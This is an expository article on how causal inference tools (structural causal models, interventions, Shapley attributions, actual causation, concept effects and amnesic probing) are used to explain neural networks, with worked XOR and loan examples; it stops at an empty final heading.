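# Causal inference methods for explaining the internal mechanisms of neural networks

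## Causal models and neural networks: the background

Causal inference is the study of what happens when someone intervenes in a system, rather than just observing it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) stress in *Causal Inference* that it rests on assumptions that an analysis of correlations doesn't need. It is usually applied in medicine, economics and public policy, to questions such as whether a drug works or how a higher price would affect sales. Over the past decade, its vocabulary has been adopted by researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain why neural networks produce the outputs they do. The vocabulary suits neural networks because anyone who has a copy of a network can intervene in it, by overwriting a number in the middle of its computation and looking at what changes.

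### Structural causal models

Causal inference has several formal frameworks. Work on neural networks mostly uses the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model
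- variables V, whose values the model determines
- one function for each variable in V, which computes it from its direct causes (its "parents") and from background variables
- a probability distribution over U

The graph of an SCM has an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps to determine. If the arrows form no cycles, the values of the background variables determine the values of all the other variables.

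Their smallest example is a game with two dice, U1 and U2, in which the players see only the sum X and the difference Y:

X ← U1 + U2  
Y ← U1 − U2

There is no arrow between the sum X and the difference Y, but each carries information about the other. A player who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show one, so the difference must be zero. An intervention, written do(X = 2), instead replaces the equation for X with the constant 2 and leaves every other equation alone. In the game, this amounts to reporting a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The equation for Y has not changed, so the difference is still zero with probability one in six.

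A counterfactual describes what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) lists the three steps for computing one under their usual names: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background values from what actually happened. Action replaces the equation for the variable being changed. Prediction then solves the changed model with the same background values, because changing them would make it a different case.

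### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. An invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues includes a question at each level. In the example, a quarter of a population is naturally resistant to a disease. Nearly all the resistant people, and nobody else, have hypertension as a symptom. Doctors give a drug to 90 per cent of people with hypertension and 10 per cent of those without it. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive.

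*Association* concerns how likely a patient who took the drug is to survive. The probability is 0.74, compared with 0.32 for patients who did not take it, so the drug looks highly effective from the records alone.

The *intervention* question is how many people would survive if a health official gave everyone the drug. Only the resistant quarter would survive, so P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.25. If nobody took it, the figure would be 0.40. The drug is harmful on average, but the records don't show this because doctors gave it mostly to resistant people.

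The counterfactual question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. The answer, calculated from the equations, is about 2 per cent. No trial could measure this directly, since the patients are dead.

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse does not hold. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all SCMs, in the measure-theoretic sense, data from one level, however much is collected, do not determine the answers at higher levels.

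Assumptions about the causal graph can make it possible to answer an interventional question from records alone. Pearl gives a formula for the case in which one recorded variable accounts for all the confounding between treatment and outcome. The formula takes the survival rate among the treated within each group of that variable and averages the rates, weighted by group size. In the drug example, the symptom is such a variable. All treated patients with the symptom survive, as do 1.6 per cent of treated patients without it. The groups make up 23.75 and 76.25 per cent of the population, so the weighted average is 0.25, which is the correct interventional answer. But the formula is reliable only if the graph that justifies it is correct, and the data in this example cannot show whether it is.

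### A neural network is an SCM with known equations

A neural network is made of small computing units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units sit in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input, so the computation runs in one direction from input to output. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are then saved in a file as fixed numbers.

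The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") makes a convenient miniature. It returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A perceptron, the simplest kind of single unit, cannot compute it, but two layers can:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)  
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)  
y = h1 − 2·h2

This is nearly the network that Jurafsky and Martin print. Theirs has a ReLU on the output as well, which makes no difference to the four results:

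| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These three lines have the form of an SCM. The inputs x1 and x2 are the background variables, and the model determines h1, h2 and y, each by its own equation. Arrows run from both inputs to h1 and h2, and from h1 and h2 to y. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a general feedforward network in the same way and notes that the input and the intervention together determine every activation, with no further randomness inside the network. If a network does use random numbers, they can be included among the background variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds a distribution over inputs, such as arithmetic prompts, to represent the behaviour to be explained. It treats the network and this distribution together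 as an SCM whose causal graph is the network's computation graph.

The network outputs 1 on the input (0, 1). The intervention do(h1 = 0) replaces the equation for h1 with h1 = 0 and leaves the equation for h2 unchanged, so h2 is still ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The output changes from 1 to 0 − 2·0 = 0, so it depends on h1 for this input.

As in the drug example, observing that h1 is 1 and setting it to 1 give different results. Suppose the four inputs are equally common. Whenever h1 equals 1 on its own, the output is 1. If we force h1 to 1 on all four inputs, the output is 1 on three of them but −1 on (1, 1), because h2 is still 1 there. Since the inputs affect both h1 and h2, the correlation between h1 and y mixes their contributions.

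Counterfactuals are much easier to evaluate in neural networks than in medicine. The input is recorded, so the experimenter doesn't have to infer any background conditions and can run the same case again with one activation changed. The earlier calculation with do(h1 = 0) was a counterfactual about the input (0, 1). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for a named activation in a deterministic network, but it is more plausible when the variable is a concept and nobody knows beforehand which activations, if any, represent it.

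Even with complete access to a network, researchers still need to match their claims to their evidence. The paper's running example is refusal, when a language model declines to answer a harmful request. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, researchers may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model uses this information. If overwriting those activations makes the model refuse more often, they may conclude that the intervention changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. If a particular change would have produced a refusal on one prompt where the model wrongly complied, that finding applies only to that run.

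### Everything known, nothing explained

In most sciences, researchers have to discover the causal mechanism. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, since its weights and activation functions account for everything it does. They add that researchers can measure and manipulate these small parts exactly, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. Yet a person can't understand from a list of weights why the model behaves as it does.

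Rediscovering the low-level causal structure by experiment does not help either. Intervening on a single neuron reveals a causal link to the neurons downstream of it, so, as *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes, the experiments reproduce the architecture that the engineers designed. For large models, the result would also be unreadable. Karimi counts mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts, as a success at exact causal discovery on the computation graph, but notes that humans cannot comprehend billions of nodes.

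The XOR network is small enough to show what is missing. As a list it is nine numbers: weights 1 and 1 with bias 0, weights 1 and 1 with bias −1, weights 1 and −2 with bias 0. As an explanation it might go like this: h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 detects that both are on, and the output is the count with 2 taken off when both are on. Nothing in the second description goes beyond the equations, but it names variables that a person can think with, "how many" and "both". (Other networks reach the same four outputs by different internal steps, and this description would be false of them.)

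Most of the difficulty, then, lies in finding the right variables. In the miniature, each variable has its own neuron. Geiger and colleagues note that in real networks, researchers think of high-level concepts as spread over many neurons, with each neuron involved in several concepts. The goal is something like an interpretation as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines it, a causal graph that explains the computation graph and is much smaller. The small graph also has to be true of the network. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories with no connection to the model's workings, and they propose causal abstraction as the standard for telling true explanations from such stories. Causal abstraction is a relation under which a simple causal model and a detailed one agree when matching interventions are made on both.

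### The world's causal model and the network's own

"Causal model" can mean either a model of the world that the data describe, such as one of diseases, drugs and patients, or the causal structure of the network's own computation. The two are often confused. Karimi distinguishes them by the questions they answer. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the structural causal model (SCM) of the world, while a question about a network's architecture or weights is about the SCM of the model.

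Suppose someone trains a network on the hospital records from the drug example to predict survival from a single input, whether the patient took the drug. A network that fits the records well will output about 0.74 for patients who took it and 0.32 for those who did not. Switching the input from 0 to 1 therefore causes the output to rise by 0.42. But giving the drug to everyone in the population lowers survival by 0.15 compared with giving it to no one. Both are true causal effects, but the first is on the network's prediction and the second is on patients' survival, so prescribing the drug because of the first would lead to more deaths.

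The same distinction applies to Pearl's 2018 argument that machine learning is limited to the level of association because it fits functions to observed data. His argument concerns what a learning system can work out about the world. Researchers can still ask questions at all three levels about the system itself.

Researchers apply causal inference to neural networks in three ways. Some build a causal model of the network's input features, or of things in the world, and use it to explain the network's predictions. This model has no variables for the network's internal states. Others replace activations in the computation graph during a run and measure the effect on the output, often to test whether the network carries out an algorithm that a person can state. A third group designs or trains the network to contain a causal model, as in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025),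 where the prediction has to pass through a layer of human-readable concepts arranged in a causal graph.

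## Explaining predictions with a causal model of the inputs

To explain a lender's risk scores, we can treat the whole network as one function that takes an applicant's details and returns a number. Some of those details affect others. Income affects spending, for example, and spending affects cash flow. Several methods add causal assumptions like these without changing the function. The causal knowledge they require ranges from almost none to a full set of equations. A person has to supply it because the data are seldom enough to determine which inputs affect which.

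### The average effect of one input

How much does income matter to the score, over applicants in general? Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, answer questions like this with an average causal effect. They start from the network as an SCM and substitute the equations of the hidden units into one another until only inputs and outputs remain. The effect of setting input x_i to the value α is then

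ACE(x_i = α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline(x_i)

where E stands for an average. The first term is the network's average output when x_i equals α in every case and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline averages the same quantity over all the values x_i can take, which count as equally likely unless the user knows better. The user supplies a trained network and a dataset, and gets back a curve for each input showing which values push the output up and which push it down.

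Running the network over the whole dataset for every value of every input would be slow, so the authors approximate the first term:

E[y | do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) · Cov)

Here f is the network and μ is the list of average input values, with α in place of the average of x_i. Cov holds the covariances of the inputs, with zeros for x_i because it no longer varies. The second term corrects for the curvature of f, and Tr sums the diagonal of a matrix.

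One of their tests shows that the attributions describe the network rather than the process that generated the data. They generated sequences whose class depended on the first three entries, and trained a recurrent network that classified 98.94 per cent of them correctly. Their method gave the third entry an effect of zero, even though that entry helped determine the class. The attribution was right about the network, because no prediction changed when they replaced the third entry with random noise in a million sequences.

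An input's average causal effect can also be zero even when changing that input always changes the output. In the XOR network described earlier, changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output if x2 is 0 and lowers it if x2 is 1. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 0.5 whatever the value of x1, so the average causal effect of x1 is zero. The same is true of x2.

The only causal assumption is that inputs do not cause one another, though they may share a hidden common cause. Fixing one input therefore does not change the distribution of the others, so the formula can use means and covariances taken directly from the data. Chattopadhyay and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for images, since a painter can recolour one patch without changing the pixels next to it. The assumption fails for a recurrent network whose output at one step becomes an input at the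 next. In that case, they rerun the network on every training sequence with the chosen value fixed, so that later inputs can change as a result.

The assumption is doubtful for loan applicants. Even if income affects spending, the formula raises income and leaves spending unchanged. The answer is still correct for someone who edits the income field on the form, but it may be badly wrong for an applicant who gets a raise, and the output does not indicate this difference.

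### Sharing out a single prediction

An applicant usually wants an explanation of one score. A widely used approach borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. The method starts from the network's average output over the data, puts in the applicant's actual features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. A feature's share is its average change over every order in which the features could enter. The shares add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

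The network can't run with some of its inputs missing, so the calculation has to average over the features that have not yet been added. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares two ways to do this. Conditioning averages only over the cases in the data that share the values of the features already added. Intervening fixes those values and averages over the remaining features across all the cases.

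Their example is about as small as possible. The function is f(x1, x2) = x1, so x2 plays no part in it. In the data, x1 and x2 are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. For the input (1, 1), the average outputs are:

| Features already in place | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. Among the cases with x2 = 1, x1 is always 1, so conditioning gives 1. Intervening sets x2 to 1 but lets x1 vary, which gives 0.5. With conditioning, whichever feature enters first raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. With intervening, x1 adds 0.5 in either order and x2 never adds anything, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0.

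Janzing and colleagues hold that intervening is correct, because a feature the function never uses should get no credit. They separate an applicant's true features from the numbers typed into the program. The true features may affect one another, but intervening on the typed numbers breaks their dependence on the true features. The only causal fact the calculation needs is that the program's inputs cause its output, so no one has to supply a causal graph of the world and risk getting it wrong.

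They therefore thought that the code in SHAP, the main software package for Shapley explanations, was right and its theory was wrong. The 2017 theory used conditioning, which the code approximated by averaging over all cases because that was easier. In their view, researchers who were working on a better approximation to conditioning were making the package worse.

They also ran experiments on linear models, in which intervening came much closer than conditioning to the correct shares. These experiments add little to the argument, because the "correct" share was defined as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what intervening computes for a linear function. They confirm that conditioning computes a different quantity, but don't settle whether that quantity is worth computing.

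*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional attribution for debugging and for finding out what a model depends on, and conditional attribution for measuring how informative a feature is about the prediction in the existing data. Suppose a lender's model never receives an applicant's ethnicity but does receive a postcode that tracks it closely. Interventional attribution gives ethnicity a share of zero, which is correct in the sense that the model doesn't use it as an input. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination would learn more from conditional attribution.

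Each version also has a practical weakness, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. Conditioning requires a model of how the features depend on each other. Intervening runs the network on feature combinations that never occur. In the small example, evaluating f at (0, 1) is harmless because f is a known formula. But a trained network's output on an impossible applicant may be more or less arbitrary.

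The "interventional" values ignore causal relations between the real features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes including these relations through a causal graph of the world, so that setting one feature also changes whatever that feature causes. In the example above, if x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 makes x1 equal 1 too, and each feature gets 0.25. If x1 causes x2, setting x2 does not change x1, and the shares are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. The data are identical in both cases, so no amount of data on x1 and x2 will reveal that a user has drawn the arrow the wrong way round and given the features the wrong shares.

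### Which facts caused this decision

Shares and averages are not much use to someone who wants to know which facts an adverse decision hung on. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of *actual causation* defines when particular facts caused a particular event. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply it to networks. The user supplies the network, one input, a rule for what counts as the outcome, and an SCM of the input features, which here must all be yes-or-no variables. The algorithm returns every set of features that meets three conditions:

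- **AC1.** The features have these values in the actual case, and the outcome occurred.
- **AC2.** The outcome would not have occurred if these features had had other values while some set of other features (possibly none) stayed at their actual values. The features that stay fixed are called the contingency.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The paper's running example is an invented bank. High income (X1) and having a guarantor (X5) depend only on background factors. The other features follow equations:

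X3 (high expenses) ← X1 XOR U3  
X2 (negative cash flow) ← (X3 AND NOT X1) XOR U2  
X4 (unsecured exposure) ← (X2 AND NOT X5) XOR U4

For applicants who depart from the usual pattern, a background factor U equals 1 and reverses the rule. The applicant has high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. U2 and U4 are 1, and U3 is 0. The network's risk score is 0.66, and the bank treats scores of 0.5 or higher as high risk.

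Switching off high expenses and letting the equations run changes no other input and lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Switching off negative cash flow also switches on unsecured exposure (X4), because U4 reverses the rule for X4, and the applicant stays high risk. If X4 is instead held at its actual value, the score drops below 0.5, so negative cash flow is also a cause, with X4 as its contingency. No other set qualifies. High income, for instance, is not a cause, because switching it off leaves the applicant high risk under every contingency.

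The bank's customer might object to the answer about cash flow because, under the bank's own equations, improving cash flow alone would not have helped. The definition identifies what contributed to the decision, which is not necessarily what the customer should change.

Checking every possibility soon becomes impractical. Each feature can belong to the candidate cause, stay fixed as part of the contingency, or follow its equation, so *n* features allow roughly 3ⁿ combinations. Strobel and colleagues check many combinations at once. For a given candidate, they leave the roles of the other features undecided and compute the range of values each could take. They pass these ranges through the SCM, where arithmetic replaces logic (A AND B becomes a × b), and then through the network layer by layer. The resulting range is guaranteed to contain every possible score. If all of it is at or above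 0.5, no contingency can work and the algorithm drops that group of combinations. If all of it is below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. If the range includes both, the algorithm assigns a role to one more feature and checks each half separately. For high income, the first range runs from 0.08 to 1.00. After splits on cash flow and expenses, all four pieces lie above the threshold. The algorithm checks small candidates first and skips any set that contains a known cause, which ensures that AC3 holds.

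In the worst case this is no faster than trying everything, and the authors show that it can be slower. On randomly generated SCMs with networks trained to match, it did much better. With a limit of 180 seconds, it finished every run up to 28 variables, which allow about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations, while exhaustive search failed on every run from 22 variables upwards. Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7 per cent had more than one minimal cause. A method that reports a single reason for a decision will therefore often leave out others that are just as good. (Another 18.3 per cent had no cause at all: no permitted change moved the output far enough.)

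They also tried the method on a real decision problem. SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, reinvestigates a small sample of households each year to find errors in their benefits. They trained a network on the programme's records to flag households for review, and built an SCM with 20 yes-or-no features from the federal regulation. Ten of these features follow from the other ten by rule. For example, a household passes the gross-income test if its income is low enough or if it has an elderly or disabled member. The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles, and the algorithm found a median of 23 minimal causes for each.

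Ignoring the rules and treating all 20 features as independent raised the median to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found this way, 14.9 per cent were spurious, because the change no longer reversed the decision once the dependent features were updated by their rules. That figure comes from 11 profiles and one rather weak network, which was right 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.3 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Even if they are rigorous, 23 causes are a lot for a caseworker to read.

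An SCM is also unusually easy to build for SNAP, because its arrows are legal definitions that anyone can look up, though the one used here simplifies them by leaving out deductions and state waivers. In other domains, someone has to draw the graph from expertise or infer it from data, and the algorithm's guarantee that it finds all and only the minimal causes holds relative to that graph. For a second applicant in the bank example, lacking a high income is a cause by itself under the SCM, because a change in income also changes expenses and cash flow. Without the arrows, no single feature is a cause, and the only causes are three different pairs of features. Karimi proves that the true causal model would be enough to answer all the standard questions of explainable AI, but the proof defines a correct answer as whatever the true model gives, so it doesn't help people whose model may be wrong.

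### Effects of concepts

Images and texts raise a different difficulty. An image classifier has no input called "car", only pixels, and the effect of one pixel explains nothing. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, put the concepts into the causal model as causes of the image. The image then determines the classifier's output. For a concept C that is either present or absent,

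CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

This is the average change in the output if C were present in every image rather than absent, with everything else the same.

An experiment with pictures of coloured bars illustrates the need for the causal concept effect (CaCE). A classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical ones were green. The classifier nevertheless learned to use orientation alone. Recolouring a bar did not change its answer, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, an earlier method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction in the activations, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

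Natural images are harder to recolour than the bars, so the method uses a generative network to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. On the bars, where the result could be checked, one way of generating pairs worked well and another worked badly. With 99 per cent of horizontal and 50 per cent of vertical bars red, the true effect was 0.39. Generating both images from scratch gave an estimate of 0.44, while regenerating a real image with the colour flipped gave 0.04.

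The user chooses the concepts and assumes that each can change while the others stay fixed, which is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts. The generative network models how the concepts affect the image, but it learns this from the same biased data as the classifier. If bicycles and cars usually appear together, the network may add a car whenever the user asks for a bicycle, and the estimated effect of bicycles would then include the effect of cars.

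For text, Amir Feder and colleagues proposed CausaLM in 2021, which estimates a concept's effect without writing altered sentences. It trains another version of the language model until the concept can no longer be predicted from the model's representation of the text, while preserving information about a related concept that the user names as a possible confounder. The estimated effect is the difference between the predictions from the new representation and the old one. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, note that this can only estimate what happens when a concept disappears, not when it changes from good to bad. The user relies on causal knowledge to choose the confounder. If the choice is wrong, the training may also remove information about a correlated concept, and the method will attribute both concepts' effects to one.

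Before CEBaB, there was little natural text on which to check such estimates. CEBaB took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them, changing one aspect of the meal and keeping everything else the same. For example, a review that praised the lobster and the decor but complained about a rude waiter might be rewritten to call the lobster terrible and leave the rest unchanged. The four aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled each text for every aspect and rated it from one to five stars.

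The difference between a model's outputs on two versions of a review is the effect of that aspect on the model for that review. An explanation method has to predict this difference without seeing the rewritten text. Because people rated the same texts, the data also give the effect of each aspect on human ratings. For a change from negative to positive, in stars:

| Aspect | Human ratings | Ratings by BERT, a language model |
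|---|---|---|
| food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues call the two well aligned, but service changed the model's rating by almost half a star more than it changed the human one. Anyone who took the model's effects as facts about diners would overestimate how much service matters to them.

The main result in 2022 was that a simple baseline performed best overall. It finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs on the two. Most of the published techniques, including CausaLM, did worse. The models were small by current standards, and the texts were short. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) later used the rewritten reviews as training data for causal proxy models.

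CEBaB's instruction to keep everything else the same is also, in effect, a causal assumption. If a noisy room makes diners less patient with the staff, noise affects the rating partly through their opinion of the service, and an edit that changes only the remarks about noise misses that part of the effect.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a successor, includes such indirect effects by defining a full SCM for each of three tasks: screening CVs, detecting diseases from forum posts, and predicting violence against nurses. The SCM generates a value for every concept, and GPT-4o turns these values into a text, using a persona and a template to add variety. To make the counterfactual version, *LIBERTy* changes one concept, propagates the change through the equations, and has GPT-4o generate a new text with the same persona and template. In the CV data, changing the applicant's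 gender can therefore also change their education and work experience.

They tested eight explanation methods on five models. The best was again a form of matching, which uses a network fine-tuned for the task to search other generated texts for the most similar one that has the changed concept. Its average error was 0.34, where zero is perfect, and it ranked pairs of concept changes correctly by importance 74 per cent of the time. Asking a language model to write the altered text had beaten matching on CEBaB, but here it ranked the pairs correctly only 49 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The researchers suspect that language models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating human edits, which were the standard of correctness there.

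The graph in this benchmark is correct because the researchers used it to generate the texts. They do not present it as a true picture of hiring or disease. A high score therefore means that a method can recover effects in data generated from known equations. With real CVs, an employer would have to decide whether gender affects education among the applicants. If the employer's graph wrongly includes that arrow, the estimated effect of gender on the hiring model's predictions will include the effect of changes in education that a change of gender would not cause.

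## Why an external causal model leaves the internal states unexplained

If the employer's graph correctly shows the causal relationships between gender, education and work experience, the employer can work out how the hiring model's score would respond to a change in an applicant. But even a perfect graph would not show how the network computes the score from the CV, because many different computations produce the same scores.

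### Two networks with the same outputs

The earlier XOR network has one hidden unit that counts the inputs that are on and another that detects when both are. Call it the counting network. A different pair of hidden units does the same job:

g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)  
g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)  
y = g1 + g2

In this network, which we call the difference network, g1 is 1 when only x1 is on, g2 is 1 when only x2 is on, and the output is g1 + g2.

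| x1 | x2 | h1, h2 (counting) | g1, g2 (difference) | y (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Any method that treats a network as a single function of these inputs must explain both networks in the same way. The Shapley shares are identical, and so are the actual causes of each output. An SCM for the inputs makes no difference. If x1 causes x2, an intervention on x1 changes which pair of inputs the network receives, but both networks still return the same output for that pair. Nor does it help that Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from an SCM of the network itself, since their method eliminates the hidden units. (TCAV and CausaLM do use activations, so this argument doesn't cover them.)

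Interventions on the hidden units give different results in the two networks. On the input (0, 1), do(h1 = 0) changes the counting network's output from 1 to 0. In the difference network, do(g1 = 0) leaves the output at 1, because g1 was already 0. The numbering of the units is arbitrary, but pairing h1 with g2 instead would not remove the difference. Setting h1 to zero turns off the output on both (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas setting only g1 or only g2 to zero does not turn it off on both.

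These two networks differ on fractional inputs. On (0.5, 0.5), the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. But testing more inputs is not always enough, because networks with different hidden units can agree on every input. Suppose we add two hidden units to the counting network that both compute ReLU(x1), with output weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel on every input, so the enlarged network computes the same function as before. Yet setting just one of the new units to zero changes the output whenever x1 is positive.

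### Variables that the network may not have

Someone might still hope that a network that predicts well has picked up the variables of a good causal model. The XOR networks show that this doesn't follow. Take the external model

B ← x1 AND x2  
y ← x1 + x2 − 2B

The causal model gives the right output on all four inputs and for every intervention that turns x1 or x2 on or off. Its variable B, which represents whether both inputs are on, is h2 in the counting network. In the difference network, both hidden units are zero on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), so B cannot be computed from the hidden layer.

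In the loan example, the bank's equations derive cash flow from income and expenses, but the network receives cash flow as an input, so it does not need to derive it. The same is true of the synthetic tests by Strobel and colleagues, who generated the input features from an SCM but computed the target outputs by applying a separate, randomly initialised network to those features. A network can fit such targets without computing any input feature from another.

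Strobel and colleagues would not count this as an objection, because they deliberately separate the SCM from the network. The SCM supplies domain knowledge and defines what an intervention on an applicant means, while the network is the fixed predictor whose output needs explaining. They accept that a network may learn statistical dependencies that overlap with the SCM's, but hold that it doesn't represent them explicitly as causal mechanisms. They don't test this second claim, and it may be false of some networks. The separation is reasonable for their purpose, since an applicant can get a correct answer about which facts a refusal depended on without anyone examining the hidden units. But a developer who wants to know how the network combines those facts has to examine them.

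### Readable but unused

Researchers can look for the variables in the activations with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from those activations. As in the earlier refusal example, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

No probe can recover x1 from the counting network's hidden layer, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations. Adding a third hidden unit that computes ReLU(x1) and has an output weight of zero lets a probe recover x1 perfectly from the new layer, but changing that unit never affects the output.

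Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, looked for the same situation in BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to predict a property of each word from BERT's final-layer activations. They then removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. After this, they passed the altered activations to the output layer and counted how many words BERT still predicted correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

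The input still contained the words to be predicted, so BERT started out with about 94 per cent of them right. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
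| end of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing that information did not reduce the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, so the output layer apparently depends on that information.

To erase grammatical dependency labels, which describe a word's role in its sentence, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions. Accuracy fell to 7 per cent, and they count dependencies among the properties that BERT needs. But removing 738 random directions as a control lowered accuracy to 12 per cent, so most of the damage may have had little to do with dependencies.

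The result for phrase boundaries applies only to BERT's last layer, so it does not show that BERT ignores phrases. Elazar and colleagues suspect that earlier layers have already used the information. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the random control did. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and a network might use the same information in another form. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a network does not necessarily use the information a probe can read from it.

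Probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal across their six properties, though six is too few to establish much. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2, another language model. For each property, the experiment removed the 96 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that pass information between words, that mattered most for reading off that property. The harm to word prediction did not track how well a probe had done. The removed heads may also have carried other information.

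### The true causal model as a target

Karimi argues that all explanations of AI systems aim at the causal model of the relevant system, whether the question concerns the world or the network. The paper reduces requests for explanation to six questions. Two concern the data (what explains their distribution, and which factors generate them), two concern the network (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and two concern a single decision (why it came out this way, and why it would differ for another input). Karimi then states two theorems about the true SCM:

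- **Sufficiency.** Full access to the true SCM is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided that it has no cycles, no unmeasured confounders and well-defined background variables.
- **Necessity.** A model that differs from the true SCM in even one equation, or in the distribution of its background variables, gives a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one of the six.

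Both theorems follow almost directly from their premises. The first defines a correct answer as the one the true SCM gives. The second assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two different SCMs, which is nearly the conclusion. Karimi denies that the result is a tautology and compares the true SCM to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor possible in principle. Nobody has that classifier either, but it defines what real classifiers approximate.

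That is a fair defence of having a target, but the true SCM must contain more than its name suggests. Karimi introduces it as a model of the process that generated the data, but in the proof its variables include the network's hidden layers. These are necessary because the counting and difference networks could operate in the same world, with the same inputs and outputs, and still have different internal mechanisms. Even a perfect causal model of applicants alone therefore cannot meet Karimi's standard.

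The assumption that the true SCM is available is usually false for the world. Karimi concedes this, and grants that causal discovery may be as hard as the problem it was supposed to solve. The assumption is true for the network, though the full list of equations is, as noted earlier, unreadable. Karimi's remedy is to group the low-level variables into ones that people can understand, but he recognises that no single grouping is correct for everyone. If that is right, there may be no unique true model at the level where people want explanations.

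### What a robust agent must have learned

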